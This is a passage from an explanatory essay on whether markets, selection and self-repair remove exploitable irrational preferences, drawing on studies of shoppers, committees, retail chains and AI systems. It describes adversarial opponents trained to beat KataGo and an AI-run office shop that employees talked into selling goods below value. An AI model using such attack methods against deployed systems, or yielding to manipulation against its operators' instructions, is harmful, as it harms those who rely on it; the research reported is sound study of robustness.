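Now consider an agent that stakes 10% of its wealth when a broker describes a bet as having a 60% chance of winning, but 30% when the broker describes the same bet as having a 40% chance of losing. No utility function over amounts of money can explain the difference. But the agent's wealth typically grows by about 1.5% a round under either description, and it will almost certainly outlast the risk-neutral agent. Blume and Easley report more generally that traders who follow rational investment rules can lose out to traders whose rules no rational agent would choose, because the outcome depends on how fast each rule makes wealth grow.

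Breaking the axioms can even protect a trader. In 2008 Scott Condie studied traders who have a range of credences and judge every bet by the worst case within it. If such a trader, with a range from 0.5 to 0.7, joined Ada and Ben's market, the price of an A ticket would stay between 0.5 and 0.6. That is inside the newcomer's range, so the newcomer would never bet and would live on a steady income. Ben, whose single credence of 0.5 satisfies the axioms, would bet and vanish.

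This protection works only when the economy as a whole carries no risk. If total wealth is uncertain, some traders must bear the risk, and they earn a reward for it. Condie found that a trader whose range has the truth in its interior will then disappear if the market also includes expected utility maximisers with correct beliefs. The trader either refuses the risk and falls behind, or accepts some and behaves like a trader with wrong beliefs.

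Incoherent traders lose money when someone exploits them with a money pump or a Dutch book, but these losses have the same effect as any other trading loss. A circular preference that nobody trades against costs a trader less than a coherent belief that is slightly wrong.

### Selection and self-repair

Market selection is a poor model of how an agent would modify itself, because the two processes favor different things. Omohundro's agent looks for changes that improve it by its own standards, while the market shifts wealth toward traders whose strategies make wealth grow, whether or not they value growth.

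Almost any agent has a reason to improve the belief term of its survival index, because accurate beliefs help it get more of what it wants. If Ben could rewrite himself and found good evidence that the chance of A was 0.6, he would adopt that credence. The other term is the discount factor. If Ada's is 0.95 and she learns that more patient traders will eventually own everything, she still has no reason to become more patient, because by her present standards the consumption she would give up now is worth more than the wealth she would have later. Like the agents in Everitt and colleagues' model that judge every rewrite by their current utility function, she would keep her discount factor and let her share of the wealth shrink.

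The risk-neutral agent would not repair itself either. It loses nothing by its own standards, so it has no vulnerability in Omohundro's sense, and searching its own code thoroughly would confirm that it should stake everything. If many such agents made separate bets alongside a few that followed the Kelly rule, nearly all the risk-neutral ones would soon be ruined. None of the agents would have changed, but an observer who saw only the survivors might conclude that self-modifying agents learn to be careful with their resources.

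## When exploitable people and firms are left alone

Bales points out that a money pump works only if someone knows about the agent's weakness, wants to use it and has the means. Such people may be rare. Suppose one in a hundred of the people an agent deals with could work out its preferences, one in ten of those would be willing to profit from them, and one in ten of those owns the right goods. The agent would then meet, on average, one exploiter for every 10,000 people it deals with.

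Looking ahead may also protect someone with circular preferences from exploitation. Suppose the Bay Area driver sells his car, and a taxi company offers him a three-stage round trip from Palo Alto to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto. If he looks ahead, he knows that once he is in Berkeley he will want to go on to Palo Alto. Leaving San Francisco therefore means ending up in Palo Alto, which he likes less than San Francisco. He takes the first ride and refuses the second, so he pays one fare, for a move he wanted.

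*Money Pump with Foresight* argues that foresight no longer protects the agent if the exploiter is persistent. Suppose the taxi comes back every hour for three hours, even after a refusal, and always offers him the next stage from wherever he is. In the third hour he will accept. In the second hour, accepting will therefore take him two cities on by the end, and refusing will take him one. He prefers the city two stages on, so he will accept then too. In the first hour, accepting will eventually take him back to Palo Alto, and refusing will leave him in Berkeley. He prefers Palo Alto, so he accepts and pays three fares to get home, even though he predicted every step correctly.

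### Competition between exploiters

If one taxi company can profit from the driver, others will want to as well, and competition between them may reduce or eliminate the profit. The economist David Laibson illustrates this with apples in his 2018 lecture slides, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*. Someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life may value one at $10 million, but they will pay the same price as everyone else, because any shop that charged more would lose the sale. But if they believe that only one farm's apples will save them, the farmer can charge them almost anything.

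In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved a theorem about this kind of protection for people whose preferences change with time. In Laibson's worked example, a person has 3 units of food for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. His enjoyment of each day's food is the logarithm of the amount, and on any day he counts enjoyment on each later day half as much as enjoyment now. On day 1 he therefore wants equal amounts on days 2 and 3, but on day 2 he wants twice as much that day as on day 3. He doesn't foresee this change of mind.

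A monopolist can exploit him with two offers that he finds just good enough to accept. But if many traders compete to serve him, he can exchange a unit of food on any day for a unit on any other day.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What he starts with | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Monopolist, after the trade on day 1 | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| Monopolist, after the trade on day 2 | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
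| Competition, after the trade on day 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| Competition, after the trade on day 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

The monopolist leaves him with less food on each day. In a competitive market he makes the same two changes of plan, and they cancel out. His preferences are just as inconsistent, but a trader who tried to keep 0.17 units on the first exchange would lose him as a customer to a rival who offered 2.95, 1.47 and 1.47 units and kept 0.11. That rival would then lose him to someone who kept even less.

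The theorem holds whatever people believe about their own future behaviour, even if they are very wrong. It requires time-separable preferences, meaning that the value of what someone consumes on one day does not depend on what they consume on another. This excludes habits and addictions. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative condition on how tastes change that also prevents people from impoverishing themselves in a market. The theorem describes a market in equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand, but Gabrieli and Ghosal showed that such prices may not exist when people's preferences are inconsistent over time.

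Trading must also be free. Yariv and Laibson (2004) found in *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the work, that if trades have a cost, people can still trade themselves into a loss, but plausibly only if they mispredict their own behaviour. Suppose each exchange in the example uses up 0.05 units. The person pays once to even out days 2 and 3 and again to undo the change, which leaves 5.90 units. Someone who knew on day 1 that he would change his mind would not have paid for the first exchange.

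The same reasoning suggests that competition would only partly protect the driver with circular preferences, although the theorem is not about him. Rival taxi companies would push the fare down to what it costs to run a taxi, which would remove the exploiter's profit. They could not push it any lower, so he would still waste fuel and the taxi driver's time on every lap.

It also doesn't ensure that people end up with something they like. Laibson gives a second example, in which a person starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for days 1, 2 and 3 and knows exactly how his preferences will change. He realises that on day 2 he will take some of the food meant for day 3. Since he can't save it for day 3, he eats more on day 1, and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. He still has 6 units in total, so nobody has exploited him, but on all three days he likes this result less than what he started with. A binding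 contract could prevent this, as long as no third party offered him a way out, but he would be stuck with the contract if something unexpected happened.

### Where exploitation lasts

The consumers in Laibson and Yariv's model know what they are buying and misjudge only what they will want later. Competition offers less protection to people who misjudge the goods themselves.

In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) studied people who ask one previous buyer of a lottery how it turned out, and buy it themselves if that person did well. They showed that a market can exploit such people through speculative trade in an asset with no value of its own.

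Suppose, for example, that the price of a worthless token is either 1 or 3 each day, with equal chance, regardless of the previous day's price. A few people buy one every day out of curiosity and sell it the next. A newcomer asks one of them how it went and buys a token if the answer is "I made a profit." That answer is possible only if the price was 1 yesterday and is 3 today. So the newcomer buys at 3 and sells tomorrow at 3 or 1, losing 1 on average with no chance of a gain. Tomorrow's newcomers may ask somebody luckier, so these losses don't deter them.

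An honest competitor can make money by undercutting a trader who charges too much for food, but not by telling these people that the token is worthless. Someone could profit by selling tokens now for later delivery, which would tend to lower the price, but only if the market allows such sales. These people lose money because nobody bets against the token, whereas Ben, in the last section, lost his because Ada could bet against him.

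Hidden charges can survive competition too. Laibson's slides describe a model that he and Xavier Gabaix published in 2006. Suppose it costs a bank $100 a year to run an account, and half of its customers are naive and run up $90 a year in unexpected fees. The other half know about the fees and avoid them with effort worth $20. Competition forces the bank to break even, so it charges $55 a year for the account.

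| Customer | Price of account | Hidden fees | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, at the bank with hidden fees | $55 | $90 | $0 | $145 |
| Careful, at the bank with hidden fees | $55 | $0 | $20 | $75 |
| Anyone, at a bank without hidden fees | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

A bank without hidden fees gains nothing by advertising the difference to naive customers, because anyone who understood the advertisement would become a careful customer, and careful customers pay less at a bank with hidden fees. Naive customers are $45 a year worse off than they would be at the honest bank, but no bank profits from them, because the money goes toward making the account cheaper for careful customers. This stops working only if naive customers make up less than about 22% of the total, because the account then costs more than $80 and careful customers do better to leave.

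Laibson also reports an experiment in which researchers sold goods in 80 eBay auctions. Buyers paid a total of $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14 when it was $3.99, so their bids did not fully account for the shipping charge. Even people who expect hidden charges can misjudge them. In the model in *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers* (Antler and Spiegler, 2025), consumers try to infer hidden charges from the advertised price using their own imperfect theories. The hidden charges are lower than in a market where consumers infer correctly, but the total price is higher.

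More competitors don't necessarily help buyers. If buyers choose between identical products with some random error, sellers can charge more than their costs, because a buyer won't always notice the cheaper one. The slides show that when the errors follow a bell curve, going from 10 sellers to a million reduces the markup by only about two-thirds. Sellers also gain by making their products harder to compare.

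### How much could someone pump from a shopper?

Anyone who wanted to exploit shoppers with inconsistent preferences could easily find them. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) uses supermarket records to calculate how much such shoppers could lose.

Suppose that in March bread costs $2 and milk $1, and a shopper buys 11 loaves and 9 cartons for $31. In April the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 9 loaves and 11 cartons, again for $31. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost only $29. If the shopper always prefers more food to less, no fixed ranking of the baskets explains both choices. A trader who could buy each basket in the month when it costs $29 and sell it to the shopper in the month when the shopper pays $31 would make $4, about 6% of the $62 the shopper spends.

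The records covered 494 households that shopped at four stores in a Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. Echenique and colleagues grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households (80%) were inconsistent at least once. The typical inconsistency would have let a trader take about 6% of what the household spent in the periods involved, or $12.80 on a monthly food bill of $213.

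The 6% applies to spending in each inconsistent pair of periods, not to everything the household spent on food. The 26 periods form 325 pairs, and the households with any inconsistency had only about three inconsistent pairs each. Three pairs at 6% of two months' spending come to about $77 over two years, out of about $5,500 spent on food. A trader would have had to collect that in small amounts from someone who could walk away at any time.

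To sell the shopper the March basket for $31, the trader would also have to buy it at April's prices before April, which is possible only if the same prices recur. Echenique and colleagues use this fictional trader only to measure inconsistency, and take no position on whether real traders drive inconsistent people out of the market.

Even finding the best pump would be difficult. A series of trades can span more than two periods, and 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ different series. Echenique and colleagues examined only those spanning up to four periods. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that calculating a household's average or median loss over all its inconsistencies is computationally hard.

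It is less clear that the households were irrational. The recorded prices ignored coupons, and Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that price errors of this size explained all the apparent inconsistencies. But they acknowledged that their test tends to miss real ones. Dunbar (2024), in *Preferences, Monetary Policy and Household Inflation*, objects that the test also allows true prices to be negative. Using records from about 11,000 households between 2001 and 2011, Dunbar found that in an average month, 30% to 40% of households made inconsistent choices from one month to the next. He interprets this as a change in their preferences. If a household stops wanting bread in April, its preferences have changed but are not inconsistent, and a trader could not count on selling it bread because it bought some in March.

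Low losses don't show that shoppers are careful, either. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided the same budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 were inconsistent. Supermarket prices rarely change in ways that would expose a flaw. The jays' circular preferences likewise did them little harm because their circumstances rarely exposed the flaw.

### What people do once somebody exploits them

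To find out whether people repair a weakness, experimenters have had to create the exploiter themselves. Most used the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic discovered in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They asked people to choose between two bets and also to price each one. One bet offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other offered a small chance of a large one. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, but not far enough.

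Suppose the safer bet is a 90% chance of $10 and the riskier one a 30% chance of $30. A subject prefers the safer bet, but values it at $8 and the riskier one at $12.

| Trade | Subject's reason | Subject's money |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the riskier bet for $12 | Values it at $12 | −$12 |
| Swaps it for the safer bet | Prefers the safer bet | −$12 |
| Sells the safer bet for $8 | Values it at $8 | −$4 |

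The subject has lost $4 and has no bet left to play.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, traded against their subjects in this way, and the reversals disappeared after about three transactions. In an earlier experiment, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985) found that after such trades their subjects' reversals involved less money but were about as common as before. These subjects behaved like the agents that limit their losses without removing the fault.

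In *Rationality Spillovers* (2003), Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren tested whether the correction spreads to choices that nobody exploits. Their subjects made two sets of decisions in the same session. The experimenters traded against any reversals in one set, which used real bets. They left reversals alone in the other set, which used hypothetical gambles, including chances of seeing wildlife. Once the trading began, reversals became less common in both sets.

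The subjects mostly corrected themselves by lowering the price they put on the riskier bet rather than changing their choice of bet. An agent with circular preferences has no neutral way to decide which preference to give up, but these subjects had a good reason to change the price. If Lichtenstein and Slovic were right, the price came from a poor method of estimation, and the choice was a better guide to what the subjects wanted.

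This repair is more general than learning to refuse one bad trade, but the hypothetical gambles had the same structure as the real ones, and the subjects answered both within minutes of each other. A person who learns not to overprice long shots may still have circular preferences about flats, or credences that add up to 1.2.

Subjects also corrected their reversals when no one exploited them. In one experiment, people bid for the bets in an auction and saw the result at once. They showed the usual reversals in the first round, but by the fifth their bids generally agreed with their choices. In another, subjects showed few reversals if they had watched a series of lotteries being played out before making any decisions. So losing to an exploiter may correct reversals mainly because the loss is vivid feedback.

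In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List studied people with much longer experience. At a sports-card show, he gave each of 148 people one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and then offered to swap it for the other. Half were professional dealers. If owning an item doesn't affect how much people like it, the percentage who swap among those given the first item and the percentage who swap among those given the second should add up to about 100%.

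| | Given the first item, swapped | Given the second item, swapped | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other visitors | 20% | 26% | 46% |
| Dealers | 46% | 44% | 90% |

Most ordinary visitors kept whichever item they happened to receive, a tendency economists call the endowment effect. Dealers barely showed it. The effect leads people to pass up good trades more often than it leads them to accept bad ones, so it is not much use to someone running a money pump.

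People who are less attached to their possessions might be more likely to become dealers. To check, List later retested some of the ordinary visitors and found that those who had traded more in the meantime had become more willing to swap. In *Neoclassical Theory versus Prospect Theory* (2004), he repeated the test with mugs and chocolate bars, which card traders don't deal in, and experienced traders again showed little or no effect. They had apparently lost a general reluctance to trade, not just their attachment to cards.

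These experiments suggest that people correct the decision that harmed them and others that look like it, but far from everything that might harm them. No subject searched for unrelated inconsistencies, as Omohundro's agent would, and subjects generally changed only after seeing what happened to their money or to somebody's bet. In this respect they resemble an evolving population more than an agent with foresight, except that they can change within an hour.

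### A board that votes in a circle

Companies have more resources than shoppers for finding their own mistakes, and they have competitors who would benefit from those mistakes. Bales points out that many companies still make their most important decisions by a method that can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors are choosing between sites X, Y and Z for a new office.

| Director | Likes best | Next | Likes least |
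|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director has a consistent ranking. But Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. A landlord who owned all three sites could in principle charge the company for moving from X to Z, then to Y, then back to X.

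The landlord would need three separate votes. If anyone proposed all three moves as a single motion, every director would oppose it, because each prefers staying at X to returning there with three removal bills. Many committees also have a rule against reopening settled questions. Once the board had moved from X to Z and from Z to Y, this rule would stop it from going back to X, so the company would pay for two moves at most. A record of refused options protects an agent with unranked options in the same way.

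A more realistic exploiter is the person who sets the agenda. If the board votes between two sites and then between the winner and the third, the last site to enter always wins.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | X against Z | Z |
| Y against Z | Y | Y against X | X |
| Z against X | Z | Z against Y | Y |

If Carol chairs the meeting and knows how the others will vote, she can put her favourite, Y, last. She meets all three of Bales's conditions because she knows about the circle, wants to use it, and controls the order of the votes. But she can't drain the company, because she shares in its losses, and she gains only her favourite of the three sites, each of which was somebody on the board's first choice.

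Circles may also be uncommon. If three directors each rank three options at random, their votes form a circle in 12 cases out of 216, or 5.6%. Directors who agree about what the company needs should produce fewer. This risk is small, and voting has a clear benefit on questions with a right answer. If each director is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time.

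A full repair would take this away. If the board let Alice decide everything, it would have a consistent ranking and be right 70% of the time. No voting method completely avoids the problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a method always gives a consistent ranking of three or more options, follows the members when they all agree, and compares any two options only by how the members rank those two, then one member's ranking always prevails.

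Bales makes a similar observation about democracies, whose preferences can change whenever the governing party does. Britain nationalised most of its steel industry in 1951, began selling it back to private owners in 1953, nationalised it again in 1967 and privatised it in 1988. Each government could have had consistent reasons, but the country paid for four reorganisations and ended up with the form of ownership it started with. Voters kept the system that allowed this, presumably because they valued being able to change their government more than they minded the waste.

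### One price in every store

Boards rarely record how much money they lose through circular preferences, so retail prices are better evidence of firms keeping a losing practice. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though customers' incomes and local competition vary widely. They estimated how strongly customers in each store respond to prices, and calculated that the median chain earns $16 million a year less than it would if it set the most profitable prices in each store.

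A chain's single price is a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense if the chain wants only profit and would gain more profit from separate prices than it would spend on setting them, even though charging a single price involves no circular preferences.

To see why a chain might not notice, suppose an item costs the chain $6. At a price of p dollars, its store in a rich area sells 100 − 10p units a day and its store in a poorer area sells 90 − 10p.

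| | Price in rich area | Price in poorer area | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $8.00 | $7.50 | $62.50 |
| One price | $7.75 | $7.75 | $61.25 |

The single price is 25 cents off in both stores, but the chain loses only 2% of its profit. It charges too little in one store but gains customers there, and it charges too much in the other but earns more on each sale. The loss grows with the square of the error, so if the best prices were a dollar apart instead of 50 cents, the chain would lose four times as much.

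Small losses therefore explain why a chain might be slow to find the problem. They don't explain very well why it would keep charging the same price in all its stores after learning that this costs $16 million a year, since a few pricing analysts cost far less. DellaVigna and Gentzkow did find that each chain's average prices roughly suit its customers. The chains seem to have got their overall price level about right and left the smaller decisions about individual stores alone, as an agent with limited resources for repair should.

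The other explanation is that a single price brings benefits that the estimate leaves out. Customers who find the same cereal cheaper across town may feel cheated, and a chain can advertise one price more easily than hundreds. People in the industry often mentioned brand image when DellaVigna and Gentzkow discussed the practice with them. If those benefits are worth more than $16 million a year, the chain has no weakness to repair.

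The same people also often mentioned inertia among managers, which doesn't fit neatly into either explanation. A manager who introduces separate prices takes the blame if customers complain, while most of the extra profit goes to the shareholders, so the manager might not gain from a change that would benefit the chain. A rival could undercut the chain in the poorer area, where $7.75 is too high, but if the rival also charges one price everywhere, it would have to cut its prices in all its other stores too.

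## Whether more capable AI systems are less exploitable

An AI developer can test a system against millions of opponents before anyone uses it, whereas a retailer can't easily find out how much money it loses through its pricing. The developer can then change the system's rules or train it further on the cases where it failed. A system that can edit its own code might even make these repairs itself, as Omohundro predicted. If greater capability leads to more repairs, the most capable systems should be the hardest to exploit.

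### Go programs that lost to weak players

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. In 2022 the strongest program anyone could download was KataGo. It learned by playing games against itself (self-play) and adjusting its neural network to predict the winner and the moves its own search favoured.

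Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, can remove the weaknesses that those copies find. When one copy exploits a flaw in the other, it wins, and training corrects the flaw. Under idealised conditions, this process provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, each copy meets only opponents that play the way it does, so training can miss flaws that a different kind of opponent would exploit.

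In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponents learned only from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which they could also consult to predict its replies. The first opponent was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points.

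The researchers blocked this trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. They then trained a second opponent, which exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and leaving it open to capture. This opponent won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, which is more than it needs to beat any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions, the opponent still won 72%.

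Both opponents are bad enough at Go that amateurs can beat them. The results therefore form a circle, in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat these opponents, and these opponents beat KataGo. KataGo's preferences are not circular, because it always ranks a win above a loss. It misjudges whether a ring of stones is safe, much as the beetle mistakes a bottle for a female. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several Go programs without a computer's help.

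KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness through training. From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games started from positions that contained such rings, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program defended well against the original opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new opponents against it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They also tested two defences of their own, one that alternated nine rounds of attack and defence and one that used a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

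| KataGo's defence | What the new opponent did | Positions KataGo searched per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Induced KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Captured a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captured a ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
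| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captured a long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |

The opponent in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. The program with the new type of network also lost to ring attacks, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly.

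That would explain why the weakness survived until 2022, but not why it survived the repair. By then KataGo had seen many rings in training. The different rings look much alike to a person, and a novice who has been told about the danger can defend against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned to defend mainly against the rings it had seen. Like natural selection, its training corrected the cases that did harm without identifying what those cases had in common.

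Both the defences and letting KataGo search further made attacks harder. But in the versions tested, from 2022 to May 2024, greater strength reduced exploitability much less than one would expect from how easily KataGo beat people.

### Choices between pairs of outcomes

A Go program's designers give it a single aim. A large language model, which is trained to continue text and then to act as an assistant, has no utility function in its code, so its preferences could easily be circular.

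To test this, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. Random answers would have produced circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1%.

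A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers represented the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If x has a mean of 2, y has a mean of 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. In questions that they could answer freely, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

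The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues took a model's decisiveness as a sign that its preferences were complete. But the owner of the Fabergé egg could have passed this test by always picking the egg over the album, even without having ranked the two.

Larger models also showed more hyperbolic discounting, which can make an agent exploitable. Their choices between $1,000 now and various sums later fitted hyperbolic discounting better than exponential discounting. An exponential discounter has a fixed discount factor, as Ada did, so its preference between two payments never changes as their dates approach. A hyperbolic discounter might divide a reward's value by 1 + 0.1n for a delay of n months.

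| | Value of $1,000 at the earlier date | Value of $1,150 two months later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier date is a year away | $455 | $479 | The later payment |
| Earlier date is today | $1,000 | $958 | The earlier payment |

A trader could charge this agent a small fee to switch to the later payment, then charge it again a year later to switch back. Laibson's monopolist exploited the same kind of inconsistency. But the models only made choices about money they could have now, so the experiment didn't show that any of them would switch back.

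### When the wording changes

*Utility Engineering* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a follow-up in which the same model compared lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. It chose the midpoint every time. When the researchers removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared.

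The follow-up shows that GPT-4o's apparent preferences depend on how someone asks. It doesn't show that they are circular, because valuing all lives equally is coherent. This sensitivity to wording may matter more for exploitation than for measurement, because an exploiter can choose the wording. The people who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other lost money because the experimenters could switch between two forms of the same question.

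A stricter test of coherence is to improve one of the options slightly, as with the dollar added to the egg. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, a series might run from saving one hectare of forest to saving a thousand. Each model compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The table shows the percentage of series in which each model always did so.

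| Model | Without step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning before answering helped every GPT-5.4 model, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one with or without it. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average, so the failures did not come from an inability to tell which version was better. A model might therefore prefer a thousand hectares of forest to a hundred, a hundred hectares to a new hospital, and the hospital to a thousand hectares, which a trader could exploit with a money pump.

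The test is strict, though, because a single reversal in six steps counts as a failure. If errors at each step are independent, a score of 58.6% could mean that only about 8.5% of steps went wrong. But a model also passes if it chooses every version equally often, and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, changed its choices very little as the versions improved. These results are good evidence against the claim that size alone makes preferences coherent, but they don't reliably rank the models.

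Stated preferences may also have little effect on how hard a model works for an outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that a single ranking predicted about 94% of the choices they had held back for testing. They then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges preferred a model's text for a high-ranked outcome to its text for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, close to chance. Telling the models to make an effort raised the figure to 76.8%.

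This makes it less likely that these rankings are goals in the sense Omohundro had in mind, but it doesn't protect the models from exploitation. A trader can exploit any program that accepts each exchange and controls someone's money, even if the program has no preference about the result. A shopping assistant may therefore lose its owner's money even if the owner's preferences are coherent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found, in tests with flights, apartments and hotels, that six models' estimates of what a person would pay could not all come from one utility function.

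### Random and systematic errors

The word "incoherence" has a different meaning in *The Hot Mess of AI* by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026). They asked how much of a model's error varies from one attempt to the next. If a model answers the same question many times, its average squared error is

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. (The researchers used related formulas for multiple-choice questions.)

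Suppose two shop assistants have to value an item worth $10. The first always says $12. The second says $8 half the time and $12 the other half.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says $12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Says $8 or $12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

If each assistant will buy or sell at the price it names, both can lose money. A customer can buy the item elsewhere for $10 and sell it to the first assistant for $12. The second assistant's losses look more like those in a money pump, because the customer can buy the item from it at $8 and sell it back at $12. But an agent can have circular preferences without any random error. The driver who makes the same pointless circuit of the Bay Area every day, for example, has an error-incoherence of zero.

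Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The models' errors were more random on questions that took longer reasoning. Even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning were more random but about as accurate. Instructing a model to reason more made its errors slightly less random in most cases, which fits the finding that reasoning improved the GPT-5.4 models' preferences.

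In a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), larger models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more random, though the trend was noisy. Randomness here means error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, which can rise even when variance falls. For example, if a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its total error falls from 10 to 2, but its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

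A customer can exploit the remaining randomness by asking repeatedly. If a model has a 2% chance of agreeing to a ruinous sale each time, and the attempts are independent, a customer who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one. The developer can reduce this risk by combining several answers before the model acts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from the same model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging works for quoting a price, but it can't undo a sale the model has already made.

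### The shop that sold too cheaply

In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a company called Andon Labs launched Project Vend, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office messaging system.

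The first phase lost money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius" because it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Customers only had to ask for lower prices and keep giving reasons for them, without needing to find circular preferences.

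Selling cubes at a loss is a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense when judged against the instruction to make a profit. But the developers had also trained the model to be a helpful assistant, and a discount pleases the customer. If the model's own goals included pleasing customers, it got something for the money it lost, as the stamp collector did. The Decoder attributes such failures to AI agents being too friendly when they lack strict guidelines. An assistant should give people what they ask for in most conversations, so the developers had little reason to train the model not to.

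For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software for tracking customers, and introduced more bureaucracy. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that it largely eliminated money-losing weeks. However, people could still manipulate Claudius.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from greater ability. Procedures can protect an agent without changing its preferences. For example, a rule against selling below cost would stop a customer from getting cheap tungsten, however persuasive their story. Similarly, a rule against reopening settled questions limits the losses of a board whose votes form a cycle. People at Anthropic made the changes after noticing that the shop had lost money.

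### Systems that rewrite their own code

Some AI systems rewrite themselves. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a program that writes software and can edit its own code, including its tools. The program makes a change and then tests the result on programming tasks, whereas the original Gödel machine would have needed a proof before making any change.

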